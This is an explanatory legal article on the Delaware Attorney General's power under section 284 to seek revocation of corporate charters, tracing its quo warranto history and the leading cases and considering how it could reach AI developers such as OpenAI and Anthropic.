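# The Delaware Attorney General's Powers to Restrain a Corporation or Revoke Its Charter

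## Background: Delaware charters and the Attorney General's three roles

The Attorney General of Delaware, the state's chief legal officer, can ask a court to revoke the charter of any corporation formed under Delaware law. Revocation ends the company's right to exist and do business as a corporation, except to settle its affairs. Section 284 of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives the Attorney General this power in cases of "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers.

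The power matters for artificial intelligence because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, both hold Delaware charters. In October 2025 OpenAI made safety and governance commitments to the Attorney General, who in return did not oppose its restructuring. It is an open question whether a state can use its powers over corporations to hold a developer to such promises. The answer depends largely on what a charter is and on whose behalf the Attorney General acts.

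### The charter as a grant from the state

A charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the document that creates a corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, anyone may form a corporation by filing one with the state. The founders must give a name, a registered office in Delaware, an agent at that office, a purpose, and the stock that the corporation may issue, if any. The purpose can be as wide as "any lawful act or activity". Later amendments count as part of the charter too. (The "OpenAI Charter" is something else: a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018, which creates no corporation.)

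Filing gives the founders benefits they could not create by private agreement. The corporation becomes a legal person separate from them and continues indefinitely unless the charter sets an end date. Its stockholders do not normally have to pay its debts, even those owed to a stranger who was injured by the company and never agreed to that limit. Lawyers call the privilege of existing and acting in this way the corporate franchise. Delaware charges for it every year under the Delaware Code's *Corporation Franchise Tax* chapter, which says a corporation pays "by way of license for the corporate franchise".

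State legislatures used to grant charters one at a time, by special act. In 1819 the US Supreme Court held in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* that a charter was a contract, which a state could not rewrite on its own. States responded by writing a power to amend charters into their corporation laws. Delaware's is in section 394, among the Delaware Code's *Miscellaneous Provisions*. It lets the state legislature amend or repeal the corporation law at will, and makes that law part of every charter so far as it fits the corporation's purposes. The same law includes section 284, so a Delaware charter is subject from the start to the Attorney General's power to seek its revocation.

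Delaware officials grant charters without considering whether a new company deserves one. If the papers are in order and the founders have paid the fees, the corporation exists. Most of the state's control comes afterwards, through the conditions for keeping the franchise.

### Why a company run from California answers to Delaware

Anthropic has its principal offices in San Francisco, but the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, lists Delaware as its state of incorporation. This is not unusual. Founders may incorporate in Delaware wherever they live, and the corporation needs no presence there beyond a registered office and an agent who can accept legal papers. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*, more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, have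 their legal home in the state.

The choice of Delaware matters because, under what US courts call the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation generally governs relations among a corporation, its directors and its stockholders, wherever those people work. Delaware law therefore determines what duties Anthropic's directors owe and to whom. The Delaware Code also prevents a corporation from using its charter or bylaws to keep claims about directors' duties out of Delaware's courts.

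Only Delaware can revoke a charter it issued. California can still sue a Delaware corporation that operates there, penalize it, or bar it from doing business in the state.

When a company deals with the outside world, for example by selling a product, hiring staff or handling personal data, it has to follow the law of the places where it does so, and its state of incorporation makes little difference.

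### Four kinds of entity

AI developers combine several legal forms, sometimes within one group of companies:

- A stock corporation issues shares. Its stockholders elect the directors and receive whatever profits the board decides to distribute.
- A charitable nonstock corporation has no stock, and nobody holds a claim on its profits. Delaware defines it by its exemption from federal tax under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, the provision for charities.
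- A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.
- A limited liability company (LLC) also shields its owners from its debts, but it is not a corporation. A separate statute governs it, and its owners set most of the rules by contract.

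Most entities registered in Delaware are LLCs. In 2025, the Delaware Division of Corporations counted 1,653,329 LLCs and 425,765 corporations among 2,287,728 entities. Section 284 covers only corporations, so it does not apply directly to an LLC through which a larger group runs its operations, though it may well apply to the parent corporation.

Section 284 covers charities. The Delaware Code extends the corporation law to nonstock corporations, with a long list of exceptions that does not include section 284. The OpenAI nonprofit could therefore lose its charter on the same grounds as any business.

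### The court and the Attorney General

The Court of Chancery, a court of equity, would hear a revocation case. Courts of equity developed to order people to do or stop doing something, while other courts mostly awarded money. The governor nominates the court's judges and the state senate confirms them. They sit without a jury and spend much of their time on corporate disputes. Appeals go straight to the Delaware Supreme Court.

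Delaware's voters elect the Attorney General, who heads the state's Department of Justice, for a four-year term. Kathy Jennings has held the office since January 2019. She largely decides whether to bring a case, and a successor may have other priorities. The companies she might sue include large AI developers with users all over the world, but she is elected by the voters of a state with about a million residents.

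The Attorney General can act against a company in three capacities. They differ in whom she represents, which companies she can reach, and what she has to prove.

As guardian of the state's franchise, the Attorney General acts for Delaware as the grantor of the charter. Section 284 is based on this role, which applies only to Delaware corporations, and to all of them. She has to show that the corporation abused, misused or failed to use its powers. If she succeeds, the court can end the corporation and appoint receivers to wind up its affairs. Partly because that outcome is so severe, the role is an awkward way to enforce a particular safety promise.

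Her role toward charities has a different basis. Stockholders can sue a business that mistreats them, but a charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to bring a case, so the law gives the task to a public official. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the Attorney General as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Consistent with that role, Jennings wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the business, keep its safety mission ahead of profit, and receive fair treatment in the deal.

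The Attorney General's oversight of a charity can also affect a company the charity controls. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit business, OpenAI Group PBC. An official with standing to question how the nonprofit uses that control has indirect influence over the company that builds the models. Anthropic is a for-profit corporation, so the Attorney General cannot approach it as she would a charity.

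Finally, she enforces general law, such as consumer protection rules, much as any other state's attorney general does. This role depends on how a company treats people in Delaware, and hardly at all on where it is incorporated. For example, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) describes how Delaware joined other states in filing a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. The states raised concerns about its safety and privacy practices and called for protections for children.

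General law has the widest reach of the three, but the Attorney General can use it only when an existing rule covers the conduct, which leaves a gap in AI safety. For example, a developer that skips a promised safety review has not necessarily deceived a consumer or broken any other general law.

OpenAI is subject to the Attorney General in all three roles because it is a Delaware corporation under a Delaware charity and sells its products to the public. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the state's Department of Justice had served the company with an investigative subpoena. A subpoena is a demand for information, and any resulting case would still need a basis in one or more of these roles.

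For other developers, the options depend on where they hold their charters and in what form.

| Developer | State of incorporation | Legal form | As of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | Delaware | Charitable nonstock corporation | October 2025 |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware | Public benefit corporation | October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Delaware | Public benefit corporation | October 2026 |
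| Alphabet (parent of Google) | Delaware | Stock corporation | 2025 |
| Meta | Delaware | Stock corporation | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Washington | Stock corporation | 2025 |
| SpaceX (parent of xAI) | Texas | Stock corporation | 2024 |

The dates matter because a corporation can change its home state. Older entries are worth checking against the company's latest filing. SpaceX gave up its Delaware charter for a Texas one in 2024, so section 284 no longer applies to it. Delaware's Attorney General has little power over SpaceX or Microsoft beyond what general law gives her. The possibility of leaving also reduces her leverage over the companies that remain, at least before a dispute begins. OpenAI has agreed to give her advance notice of significant changes in its corporate governance, which would presumably cover a move to another state.

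### Charters that lapse for unpaid tax

Delaware companies often lose their charters, without any lawsuit, because they fail to pay the franchise tax or file the accompanying annual report. These losses have nothing to do with misconduct, but people can easily confuse them with revocation because the result sounds the same.

Sections 510 to 513 of the Delaware Code set the schedule for this process. By November 30 the Secretary of State, who keeps the register of corporations, warns each delinquent company that its charter will become void unless it pays and files by the following March 1. If a company stays in default for a year, its charter is void. By June 30 the Secretary of State sends the Governor a list of the defaulters, and the Governor issues a proclamation repealing their charters. No judge takes part, and nobody has to find any wrongdoing beyond a missed payment or filing. Anyone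 who keeps using the powers of a corporation on the list risks a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

The Delaware General Assembly's *State of Delaware-Executive Department-Proclamation* shows how routine charter repeal is. On January 18, 1947, Governor Walter Bacon repealed several hundred charters at once because the corporations had paid no tax for two years. The list included Kitty's Sandwich Shoppe, mining companies, steamship lines, a Pentecostal church and the YMCA of Seaford, Delaware.

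The Attorney General has a limited role in tax cases. Once a corporation is three months behind on the tax, she can ask the Court of Chancery, on five days' notice, for an injunction that stops it from exercising its franchise or doing business within Delaware until it pays. The tax ranges from $175 a year to $250,000 for the biggest listed companies, so a large AI developer is unlikely to face an injunction or lose its charter for nonpayment except through a clerical error.

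Under section 312 of the Delaware Code, *Renewal, Revival, Extension and Restoration of Certificate of Incorporation or Charter*, a corporation with a void charter can revive it at any time by filing a certificate and paying what it owes. If the charter has been void for more than five years, the corporation instead pays three times the current annual tax. The Delaware Secretary of State's *Certificate of Revival of Charter for a Voided Corporation* lists a filing fee of $189. Revival also makes contracts that the company made in the meantime, within the scope of its charter, as valid as if the charter had never lapsed. Section 312 expressly excludes only corporations whose charters the Court of Chancery has revoked under section 284.

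## Who may ask for revocation: from quo warranto to a suit in Chancery

Only the Attorney General can start a revocation case under section 284. This rule is older than the statute and comes from a common-law proceeding called quo warranto. Delaware has replaced quo warranto for revoking charters but has not abolished it, and it is easy to confuse with a section 284 case.

### Quo warranto and the courts of equity

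"Quo warranto" is Latin for "by what warrant". In medieval England the king's lawyers used the writ to make local lords show by what right they held a court or collected a toll. Only the Crown could grant these franchises, and the right to exist as a corporation was one of them. The Crown could simply allege that the defendants were acting as a corporation without lawful warrant. The defendants then had to produce their charter, and the Crown could reply that they had forfeited it through misuse. The most famous defendant was the City of London, which lost its charter this way in 1683 and recovered it after the revolution of 1688.

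By then lawyers mostly used a later version, the "information in the nature of a quo warranto" (an information is a formal accusation by a public officer), which American states inherited. In *People v. Buffalo Stone & Cement Co* (1892), New York's highest court restated the underlying principle that a corporation must perform the duties the law sets as a condition of its existence, and that if it fails, the state that created it may end its existence. The court cited an older case about a turnpike company that had not complied with its act of incorporation.

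These cases went to the courts of law, which had juries and could punish. In 1817 New York's Attorney General instead asked a court of equity to act against the Utica Insurance Company, an insurer that had gone into banking. Chancellor James Kent refused. As Vice-Chancellor McCoun recounted in *Verplanck v. Mercantile Ins* (1831), Kent accepted that equity could hold the people running a corporation to account, as trustees, for a fraudulent breach of trust. But deciding whether the corporation itself had forfeited its charter, usurped a franchise or broken a penal law meant hearing a prosecution and inflicting a punishment, and Kent thought a court of equity should do neither. The Attorney General accepted this, filed an information in the nature of a quo warranto in the state's supreme court, and won.

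Kent's ruling left a practical gap, because the court that could annul a bank's charter was not the court that issued injunctions. In the case of the Bank of Niagara, the Attorney General sued in the supreme court, on the legislature's instructions, to annul the bank's charter. He then asked the Court of Chancery to stop the bank from issuing notes and taking deposits while that suit was pending. In March 1825, Chancellor Sanford conceded that such a power might sometimes be useful, but he found no statute or English precedent that gave it to him.

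New York's legislature closed the gap the next month. Its new act allowed the Court of Chancery to issue injunctions against banks and similar companies and to appoint receivers for them, and it let both the Attorney General and creditors apply. A later revision of the statutes let stockholders apply too.

### How Delaware gave the power to Chancery

Delaware's Court of Chancery was hearing the State's claims under corporate charters as early as 1838. In *State v. Wilmington Bridge Co*, the State claimed that a bridge company had to account to it for profits above ten percent. Chancellor Johns treated the charter as a contract, and the company's existence was not at stake. Forfeiture still required quo warranto. In *Mayor of Wilmington v. Addicks*, an 1899 Chancery case, the dispute was over whether a company had given up its perpetual charter by trying to renew it. That point could be raised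 only in a quo warranto proceeding in the name of the State, not in the course of another lawsuit.

Article IX of the Delaware Constitution of 1897 requires the legislature to provide, by general law, for the revocation of charters on the same grounds that section 284 lists. The Attorney General is to bring the proceedings, "as may be provided by law", which leaves the choice of court and procedure to the legislature, and it chose Chancery. Kent had said that a court of equity could not forfeit a charter, but in 1928 the Court of Chancery, acting under a statute, forfeited the charter of a company called Decimo Club.

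The power predates the constitution. Vice Chancellor Marvel noted in *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People* (1954) that it had existed at common law, and a historical article in *Delaware Lawyer* (2021) makes a similar point about the legislature's authority over charters.

Some of the confusion with quo warranto comes from the word "information". Under the Delaware Code of 1935, the Attorney General was to proceed by "bill in equity" or by "information in the nature of a bill in equity". *State v. United States* (1926), in which the State accused the U.S. Realty Improvement Company of obtaining its certificate of incorporation by fraud, began in the Delaware Court of Chancery with an information of that kind. Such an information is an equity pleading, whereas an information in the nature of a quo warranto belongs to the courts of law. As Marvel explained, the state's code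 revisers later replaced both of the old phrases with "complaint".

A section 284 case begins like any other civil suit in Chancery, with a complaint. Other states kept the older quo warranto form for longer. In *Attorney General v. Adonai Shomo Corp*, an 1897 Massachusetts case, Chief Justice Field held that a suit to forfeit a charter had to be an information in the nature of a quo warranto and had to follow common-law procedure from the pleadings to the trial. The parties seem to have believed they were in equity.

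In Delaware, the Court of Chancery hears revocation cases, so the same judge can also restrain the company while the case is pending. Delaware's Attorney General therefore does not face the problem that New York's had with the Bank of Niagara.

### What quo warranto still does in Delaware

Delaware courts continued to use quo warranto to decide who rightfully holds an office. In *State v. Lewis* (1903), the Delaware Court of Oyer and Terminer used it to test whether two men had the right to run a city election in Wilmington as members of the department of elections. Quo warranto could also apply to company offices. *Brooks v. State ex rel. Richards* arose from a dispute over who the directors and president of a company were. The Superior Court, Delaware's main trial court of law, first ordered the company's president to show why the court should not allow the information to be filed.

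Quo warranto can still end a corporation in one situation. Section 323, in the Delaware Code's *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023), deals with companies that defy a court. It works in steps:

1. A Delaware court issues a peremptory writ of mandamus against the corporation. Mandamus is an order to perform a legal duty, and a peremptory writ is the final form, which leaves no choice except to comply.
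2. The corporation receives the writ and disobeys it for 30 days.
3. Any party with an interest in the mandamus case, or that party's lawyer, files a statement of the disobedience with the Attorney General.
4. The Attorney General then has a duty to start quo warranto proceedings at once.
5. If the evidence proves the disobedience, the court must declare the charter forfeited.

This is much stricter than section 284. A private party can start the process, the Attorney General must sue, and the court has no discretion over the result. Nobody has to show any wider abuse of the company's powers.

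Section 323 is a serious threat to a company that defies a writ of mandamus, but the writ is hard to obtain. Courts generally issue mandamus only to enforce a clear duty that the law already imposes. An AI developer's voluntary promise to complete a safety review before releasing a model would probably not qualify, so section 323 has little relevance to a company that breaks such a pledge. A developer that ignored a Chancery injunction would risk punishment for contempt but would not trigger section 323, because an injunction is not a writ of mandamus. The writ must also come from a Delaware court, which rules out an order from California.

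### Why nobody else can sue

The Attorney General alone may bring the suit because a charter is understood as a grant from the State. If the State gave the franchise on conditions, a breach wrongs the State, and the State decides what to do about it. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *McBride v. Murphy* (1924) discussed cases that follow this logic, in which a corporation had acquired more property than the law allowed. The limit existed to protect the State, so the right to seek forfeiture belonged to the State.

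The leading Delaware decision is *Morford v. Trustees of Middletown Academy* (1940). The complaint asked the Court of Chancery to forfeit the charter of a charitable corporation. It named the Attorney General in its title and said the suit was "on the relation of" other parties, meaning they had brought the matter forward. But the Attorney General had not signed or sworn to the complaint. According to Marvel, the court upheld the academy's objection on that ground, because the Attorney General "alone" could properly be the complainant in a suit to forfeit a charter.

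OpenJurist's *25 Del. Ch*, an index to the volume of reports, lists a second opinion in the case from the same year. The academy later dissolved, and the Delaware General Assembly passed an act giving a local historical society whatever property the State had received from the dissolution.

In Marvel's own case, Attorney General H. Albert Young sued in 1954 to revoke the charter of the National Association for the Advancement of White People, which had campaigned against school desegregation in Delaware. Young sued in his own name rather than the State's. The association moved to dismiss the suit, citing a clause of the state constitution that requires "process" to run in the name of the State of Delaware and prosecutions to bear the State's name.

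Marvel rejected the argument on both points. A suit to revoke a charter is civil, so it is not a prosecution. And "process" means the papers that compel a defendant to appear and answer, which a complaint does not do by itself. The statute allowed the Attorney General to proceed by complaint on his own motion, and he had done so. (Marvel also refused a preliminary injunction, for reasons to do with the evidence of harm.)

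Together, the two rulings make a suit depend on the Attorney General's decision to bring it. In *Morford* his name was on the complaint but he had not signed it, and the case failed. In *Young* the State's name was missing, but the Attorney General had plainly chosen to act, and the case went ahead. Chancellor Seitz later heard another suit under the same section, which an Attorney General brought as plaintiff against a political club, the Fifth Ward Republican Club.

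### The 2018 amendment

Until 2018, the statute still gave private people a formal role. The Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2016) required the Attorney General to proceed either on the Attorney General's own motion or "upon the relation of a proper party". Such a party, called a relator, brings the complaint to a public official and has a role in the case, though the suit remains the official's. An example from the quo warranto era is the Delaware Superior Court's *State Ex Rel. Dunlap v. Stewart* (1881), where the Attorney General sued six men on the relation of eight others in a dispute over a church corporation.

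The change came in a set of technical amendments. *2018 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (Zeberkiewicz and Norman, 2018) reports that a council within the Delaware State Bar Association released the package for approval by the bar's corporation lawyers before it went to the legislature. The package became the Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 180* (2018), which the governor signed on July 23, according to CSC's *Delaware Senate Bills 180 and 183*. It is published in the session laws as volume 81, chapter 354. The new section 284 took effect on August 1, 2018.

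| Point | Before August 2018 | Since August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts the case | The Attorney General, on the office's own motion or "upon the relation of a proper party" | The Attorney General; the words about a relator are gone |
| Where | The county of the corporation's registered office | The Court of Chancery, in any county |
| Whom the court may appoint to wind up the company | Receivers "or otherwise" | Trustees, receivers "or otherwise" |
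| Which revocations the winding-up power covers | Those by any court, under any section "or otherwise" | Those by the Court of Chancery under section 284 |

The synopsis, an explanation printed with the bill, describes the amendment as a change to "clarify" that the Attorney General has exclusive authority to move for revocation, but the word "exclusive" does not appear in the new text. A synopsis is not law, though courts use it as evidence of what the legislature meant. Even without it, there is strong support for treating the authority as exclusive, because the constitution assigns these proceedings to the Attorney General, the court enforced that rule in *Morford* in 1940, and the legislature has now deleted the only words that suggested otherwise.

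"Clarify" seems a fair description of the effect on who controls the case, because even before 2018 a relator needed the Attorney General's signature and could not get past a refusal. Private parties did lose their recognized role in the suit, though the Attorney General may still act on a letter from one of them.

If a court other than Chancery forfeits a charter under section 323 (the last row of the table), the winding-up power in section 284 no longer covers the company. Section 279 probably fills this gap, since it allows the Court of Chancery to appoint trustees or receivers for a corporation dissolved "in any manner whatever".

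In the same month, the governor also signed a bill giving the Attorney General a similar power over LLCs, according to a state press release reproduced in Delaware Liberal's *Corrupt Delaware LLC's In Legal Crosshairs?* (2019).

### What is left for everyone else

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer has documents showing that the company ignored the safety purpose in its charter. If the engineer filed a complaint under section 284, the Court of Chancery would have to dismiss it, however strong the documents were. The court would also have to dismiss a stockholder's complaint under that section, though stockholders have other kinds of suit against directors who breach their duties. A customer whom the developer sued over an unpaid bill could not argue in defense that the company had forfeited its charter, because *Addicks* bars raising forfeiture in someone else's case. All of these people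 can petition the Attorney General, as some citizens have, but she is free to refuse.

New York's old statutes show that other arrangements are possible. In *Verplanck*, stockholders asked for an injunction and a receiver against an insurance company. They accused it of granting annuities without a separate fund to back them, trading in goods, and buying bank stock and its own shares. McCoun refused the request. He found no evidence for some of the charges and read the charter generously on others, partly because a strict reading would have exposed the company to forfeiture based on the less favorable of two meanings of a word. He thought the complaint about the company's purchases of its own shares belonged in a suit against the directors.

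The case can be cited for or against letting private people seek revocation. It shows that they can bring such a claim and that a judge can reject a weak one. But the stockholders sought the most drastic remedy available in what was largely a quarrel about management. If Delaware had a similar rule today, a rival could buy a few shares in an AI developer and sue to revoke its charter, and even a hopeless suit might frighten lenders and customers. Giving the Attorney General exclusive control prevents this, but it also means that a strong case cannot proceed if one elected official declines to bring it.

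### Whether a court can compel the Attorney General

Mandamus could very likely compel the Attorney General to act under section 323. The statute makes it "the duty of the Attorney General" to start proceedings once the statement of disobedience arrives, and mandamus exists to enforce clear duties of that sort.

Section 284 is harder to read as compelling the Attorney General to sue. It says that the Attorney General "shall proceed for this purpose by complaint in the Court of Chancery", which is better read as telling the Attorney General how to sue after deciding to, although a petitioner could argue that "shall" makes suing compulsory whenever a company has abused its powers. The sentence names no event that would trigger a duty and sets no deadline, though the legislature included both in section 323. Deciding whether a company's conduct amounts to abuse also takes judgment, and courts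 do not normally use mandamus to dictate an official's judgment. No Delaware court appears to have ordered an Attorney General to seek revocation under section 284 in a reported decision.

The legislature has more freedom than the courts to change these rules. Since the constitution leaves the procedure to be "provided by law", lawmakers could probably add to section 284 a duty like the one in section 323, to apply, for instance, when a court has already found that a company broke a binding safety commitment. The change would need the votes of two-thirds of the members of each house, as Article IX requires for any general incorporation law. Letting stockholders or citizens bring the case themselves would almost certainly require a constitutional amendment.

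## What counts as abuse, misuse or nonuse of corporate powers

The Attorney General decides whether to bring a revocation case, but she must prove a ground for it. Section 284(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lists abuse, misuse and nonuse of a corporation's "powers, privileges or franchises" as grounds, but the legislature did not define these words. Subsection (c) bars any suit for nonuse during a corporation's first two years. The rest of the law on the grounds comes from a handful of court opinions, nearly all written before 1960.

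Judges have treated abuse and misuse as one ground. In the leading case, the Chancellor found that a company had "misused and abused its franchise" and did not distinguish between the two terms. In practice, the Attorney General therefore has two grounds for complaint, wrongful use of corporate powers and failure to use them.

### Nonuse

Nonuse counts against a corporation because the State grants a franchise in the hope of some benefit to the community. In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.* (1890), Judge Finch of the New York Court of Appeals described a corporation that accepts its franchise and then holds it "in sullen silence". He wrote that the State can punish that inaction without finding any formal act by the company.

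Delaware's two-year bar on nonuse proceedings gives founders time to raise money and start work, but it does not protect a young company accused of abuse or misuse. It also does not set how much activity is enough after two years, and no reported Delaware decision seems to have settled that.

The closest Delaware example is *Morford v. Trustees of the Middletown Academy*, a case about a school charity that had first failed because the Attorney General had not signed the complaint. According to the second opinion, the academy's building housed a school from 1827 to 1929, and the charity did little in the next ten years. Four of its seven trustees then approved selling the front of its land to the United States for a post office. The school building would have stood behind the post office, connected to the street by an eleven-foot strip of land.

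The charter allowed the trustees to dispose of property as they thought best for the academy. The Vice-Chancellor nevertheless distinguished between a sale that helps a corporation pursue its purpose and one that prevents it from doing so. He said the second kind "may well be an abuse or mis-use of a power", even if it was within the corporation's powers. If the academy had still been using its franchise, the sale would probably stop it from continuing, and if it had already stopped, the sale was one more reason to forfeit the charter. The Vice-Chancellor was deciding only whether to appoint a temporary receiver, so he made no final ruling on forfeiture.

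An AI developer that is actively doing business faces little risk from the nonuse ground. An LLC faces none, because the Delaware Code allows the Attorney General to seek cancellation of an LLC's certificate only for abuse or misuse. Whether a public benefit corporation is guilty of nonuse if it pursues profit and neglects its stated benefit depends on the rules for that kind of company. The Middletown opinion is more useful to an Attorney General for its remark about misuse, which suggests that a corporation can misuse a power that its charter plainly gives it.

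### Decimo Club: a nonprofit run for profit

*Southerland v. Decimo Club* (1928) is the fullest Delaware opinion on misuse. Decimo Club began in April 1926 as a nonstock corporation to provide its members with reading rooms and a social life. A 1927 charter amendment added aims such as mutual improvement and good citizenship. The club grew to more than 60,000 members in 37 chapters.

The club's organizer, Monjar, profited from it. Under a contract with the club, he at first kept the $20 initiation fee for each member he recruited. He also owned a company called Apasco, which sold members the right to buy goods at a discount. In chapters with the Apasco service, each member paid $5 a month, of which $3 went to Apasco and $2 to the club. At the club's national convention in October 1927, Monjar's opponents took control, and the new board made him hand over Apasco's stock.

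The State argued that the club had been a sham from the beginning, but the Chancellor was not convinced. On the evidence he had, Monjar seemed mainly to have used the club to enrich himself. The new board had admitted in a letter that the club "did indirectly engage in business" under Monjar, but the letter did not show how much, and a nonprofit may do some business.

The club lost its charter because of what the new board did next. The board wanted to keep the profitable part of Monjar's idea without the legal trouble, so it divided the work among three bodies:

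- Decimo Club remained a nonprofit. It ran the social chapters and charged no dues of its own.
- The Decimo Trust of America, formed under New Jersey law, collected the money. Every club member had to join it, pay $25 on entry and then pay $5 a month.
- Decimo Industries, a Delaware corporation formed to make a profit, was to receive $3 of each monthly payment, which the trust would use to buy its stock. The other $2 paid for the club's activities.

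The trust would have had $3.6 million a year to invest if the club had reached the 100,000 members it hoped for. Decimo Industries would pay dividends to the trust, which would pass them on to the club's members, who held certificates in the trust. On paper, the club received none of the profit. The Chancellor wrote that if the arrangement had stopped there, it would have been very doubtful that the club had done anything illegal.

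But under clause 56 of the trust's founding document, all of the trust's property would go to the club when the trust ended. The trust could last no more than 50 years, and its certificate holders, all of them club members, could vote to end it sooner. The Chancellor concluded that the club was the real owner of the investments. He called the scheme a "subterfuge" and saw no difference in substance between it and a plan in which the club itself took $3 a month from each member and invested it for profit.

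The club replied that it would hold the returned assets only in trust for the certificate holders. The Chancellor found nothing in clause 56 to support this. He added that every corporation holds its assets for its members' benefit in a loose sense but still owns them.

He asked whether profit was a principal or an incidental aim of the corporation. A social club may earn some money, but he declined to set a general limit because each case depends on its facts. A nonprofit misuses its franchise when its conduct shows that making profits for itself and its members is one of its most important purposes. For Decimo Club, he found it hard to say whether fellowship or profit ranked higher. He reasoned that the legislature had given nonprofits easier terms under the corporation and tax laws and had not meant them for businesses, which could incorporate as such.

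The club's lawyers also argued that courts are reluctant to end a corporation's existence, citing *North River* among other authorities. The Chancellor answered that courts "will not hesitate" when the abuse is clear, and he ordered the charter revoked. He did not discuss any milder remedy, such as making the club give up its rights under clause 56.

OpenAI also has a for-profit company beneath a nonprofit, but *Decimo Club* would be weak authority against that structure. The club's members were to receive the profits, either as certificate holders or through the club, whereas a charity such as the OpenAI nonprofit has no owners to pay. The decision would become relevant if evidence showed that the nonprofit served mainly to enrich the people who run it or the company's investors. The Chancellor's willingness to look past the formal separation between the entities would then help the Attorney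 General considerably.

### The sugar trust and harm to the public

The company lost in *North River*, the case that Decimo Club's lawyers cited. The North River Sugar Refining Company had joined a combination of sugar refiners known as a trust. Its owners had transferred their stock to a board of eleven men in return for certificates in the combination. The board chose the company's directors, took its earnings and had it stop refining sugar. New York's Attorney General sued to dissolve the company.

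Finch required the State to show that the corporation had committed "some sin against the law of its being" that had injured the public or tended to. The wrong also had to be material and serious, not merely formal. He observed that corporations often exceed their authority in ways that affect only private rights, and that the people affected can bring their own lawsuits. His test, which Marvel later quoted in the 1954 case against the National Association for the Advancement of White People, was whether the corporation had exceeded or abused its powers and whether that threatened or harmed the public welfare.

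On the first question, the New York Court of Appeals held that conduct belongs to the corporation when everyone able to act for it takes part or lets it happen, even without a formal resolution. The company had argued that it did nothing because its stockholders had merely sold their shares. But the stockholders had voted unanimously to join the combination, the company's secretary had signed the agreement, and the directors had registered the new owners when they could have refused. An AI developer therefore could not escape responsibility for a broken safety rule just because its board let the engineers continue without recording a decision.

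The second question was easier to answer than the strict opening suggests. Finch reasoned that the State grants charters for the public benefit, so a company that gives up its independence defeats that purpose, and the harm is greater when the resulting combination dominates an industry. He did not try to show that the price of sugar had risen or that anyone had suffered a loss, and he expressly left aside the wider debate about monopoly. On this reasoning, the Attorney General would need to show a threat to the public, but could do so before anyone had been hurt.

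It is less clear that Delaware law requires public harm. Section 284 does not mention it, and *North River* applied a New York statute and does not bind a Delaware judge. In *Decimo Club*, the Chancellor revoked the charter without separately finding that the public had suffered, although he could have said that the misuse of the nonprofit form was sufficient injury. Still, if the State asked a judge to revoke a large company's charter, the judge would very likely want to know whom the company's conduct had endangered.

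### Crimes, fraud and acts outside the charter

Before revoking a charter, courts generally look for "a sustained course of fraud, immorality or violations of statutory law". Marvel thought this was because judges have been uneasy about deciding which corporate acts offend public policy. An Indiana hotel company lost its charter because it ran a gambling house. The White Circle League in Illinois was accused of violating a criminal libel statute. A Michigan company kept its charter because the State failed to prove charges against it under the lending and insurance laws. Marvel thought *Decimo Club* fit the pattern too, because it involved an attempt to get around Delaware's corporation and revenue statutes.

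In his own case, he found that the association had exceeded its charter powers and had taken an active part in getting parents to break the school attendance law. He still refused to restrain it, because the boycott no longer threatened attendance and there was no clear evidence of fraud in its handling of members' money. He was also wary of judging "controversial words and actions". The ruling concerned an interim order, so it does not establish that exceeding charter powers can never justify revocation, but it suggests that an Attorney General who can prove nothing more will struggle to win.

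In *Craven v. Fifth Ward Republican Club* (1958), the Delaware Court of Chancery dealt with ordinary lawbreaking. The club's charter mentioned charity, moral principles and support for the Republican Party. The Attorney General alleged that the club was really a place to buy alcohol on Sundays and after midnight, when sales were illegal. The Liquor Commission had convicted the club's president of illegal sales four times in seven years, and another charge was pending.

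Chancellor Seitz wrote that continued serious crimes by a corporation's agents in the course of their duties "could very well constitute the misuse of a charter". Deciding this required an "overall evaluation", which he did not have to complete at that early stage. When the club objected that the convictions were its president's and not its own, he called this a distinction without a difference. He also gave weight to evidence that the club had done very little of what its charter described. As in the Middletown case, this neglect counted against the corporation even though the complaint was mainly about something else.

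A court can revoke a charter without finding that the corporation committed a crime, as one did in Illinois when a medical college gave a degree to anyone who paid $25. The college had used a power that is useful to the public in a way that made the degrees worthless. A teaching note in an online casebook, H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), includes this case as an example, although it says that courts reserve revocation for severe and continual crimes. In 1912, however, the Tennessee Supreme Court overturned the revocation of a Nashville baseball club's charter because playing on Sundays was too minor an offense.

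The only recent Delaware example involves LLCs. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019) announced the first use of the department's new power over LLCs, against four companies linked to Backpage, a website notorious for sex trafficking. Backpage had already shut down and pleaded guilty to crimes related to promoting trafficking. Attorney General Jennings said the case set a precedent for dealing with a company "whose formation was largely used to promote criminal activity". The precedent is limited, though, because the facts were extreme and the companies consented to the judgment, so the court did not have to resolve a dispute over what "abuse or misuse" means.

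### How little authority there is

Delaware has little case law on these grounds, and what exists is old. Of the opinions that discuss them, only *Decimo Club* ended with a contested decree revoking a charter. The second Middletown opinion and the opinions by Marvel and Seitz all dealt with temporary measures, so their discussion of abuse and misuse is provisional.

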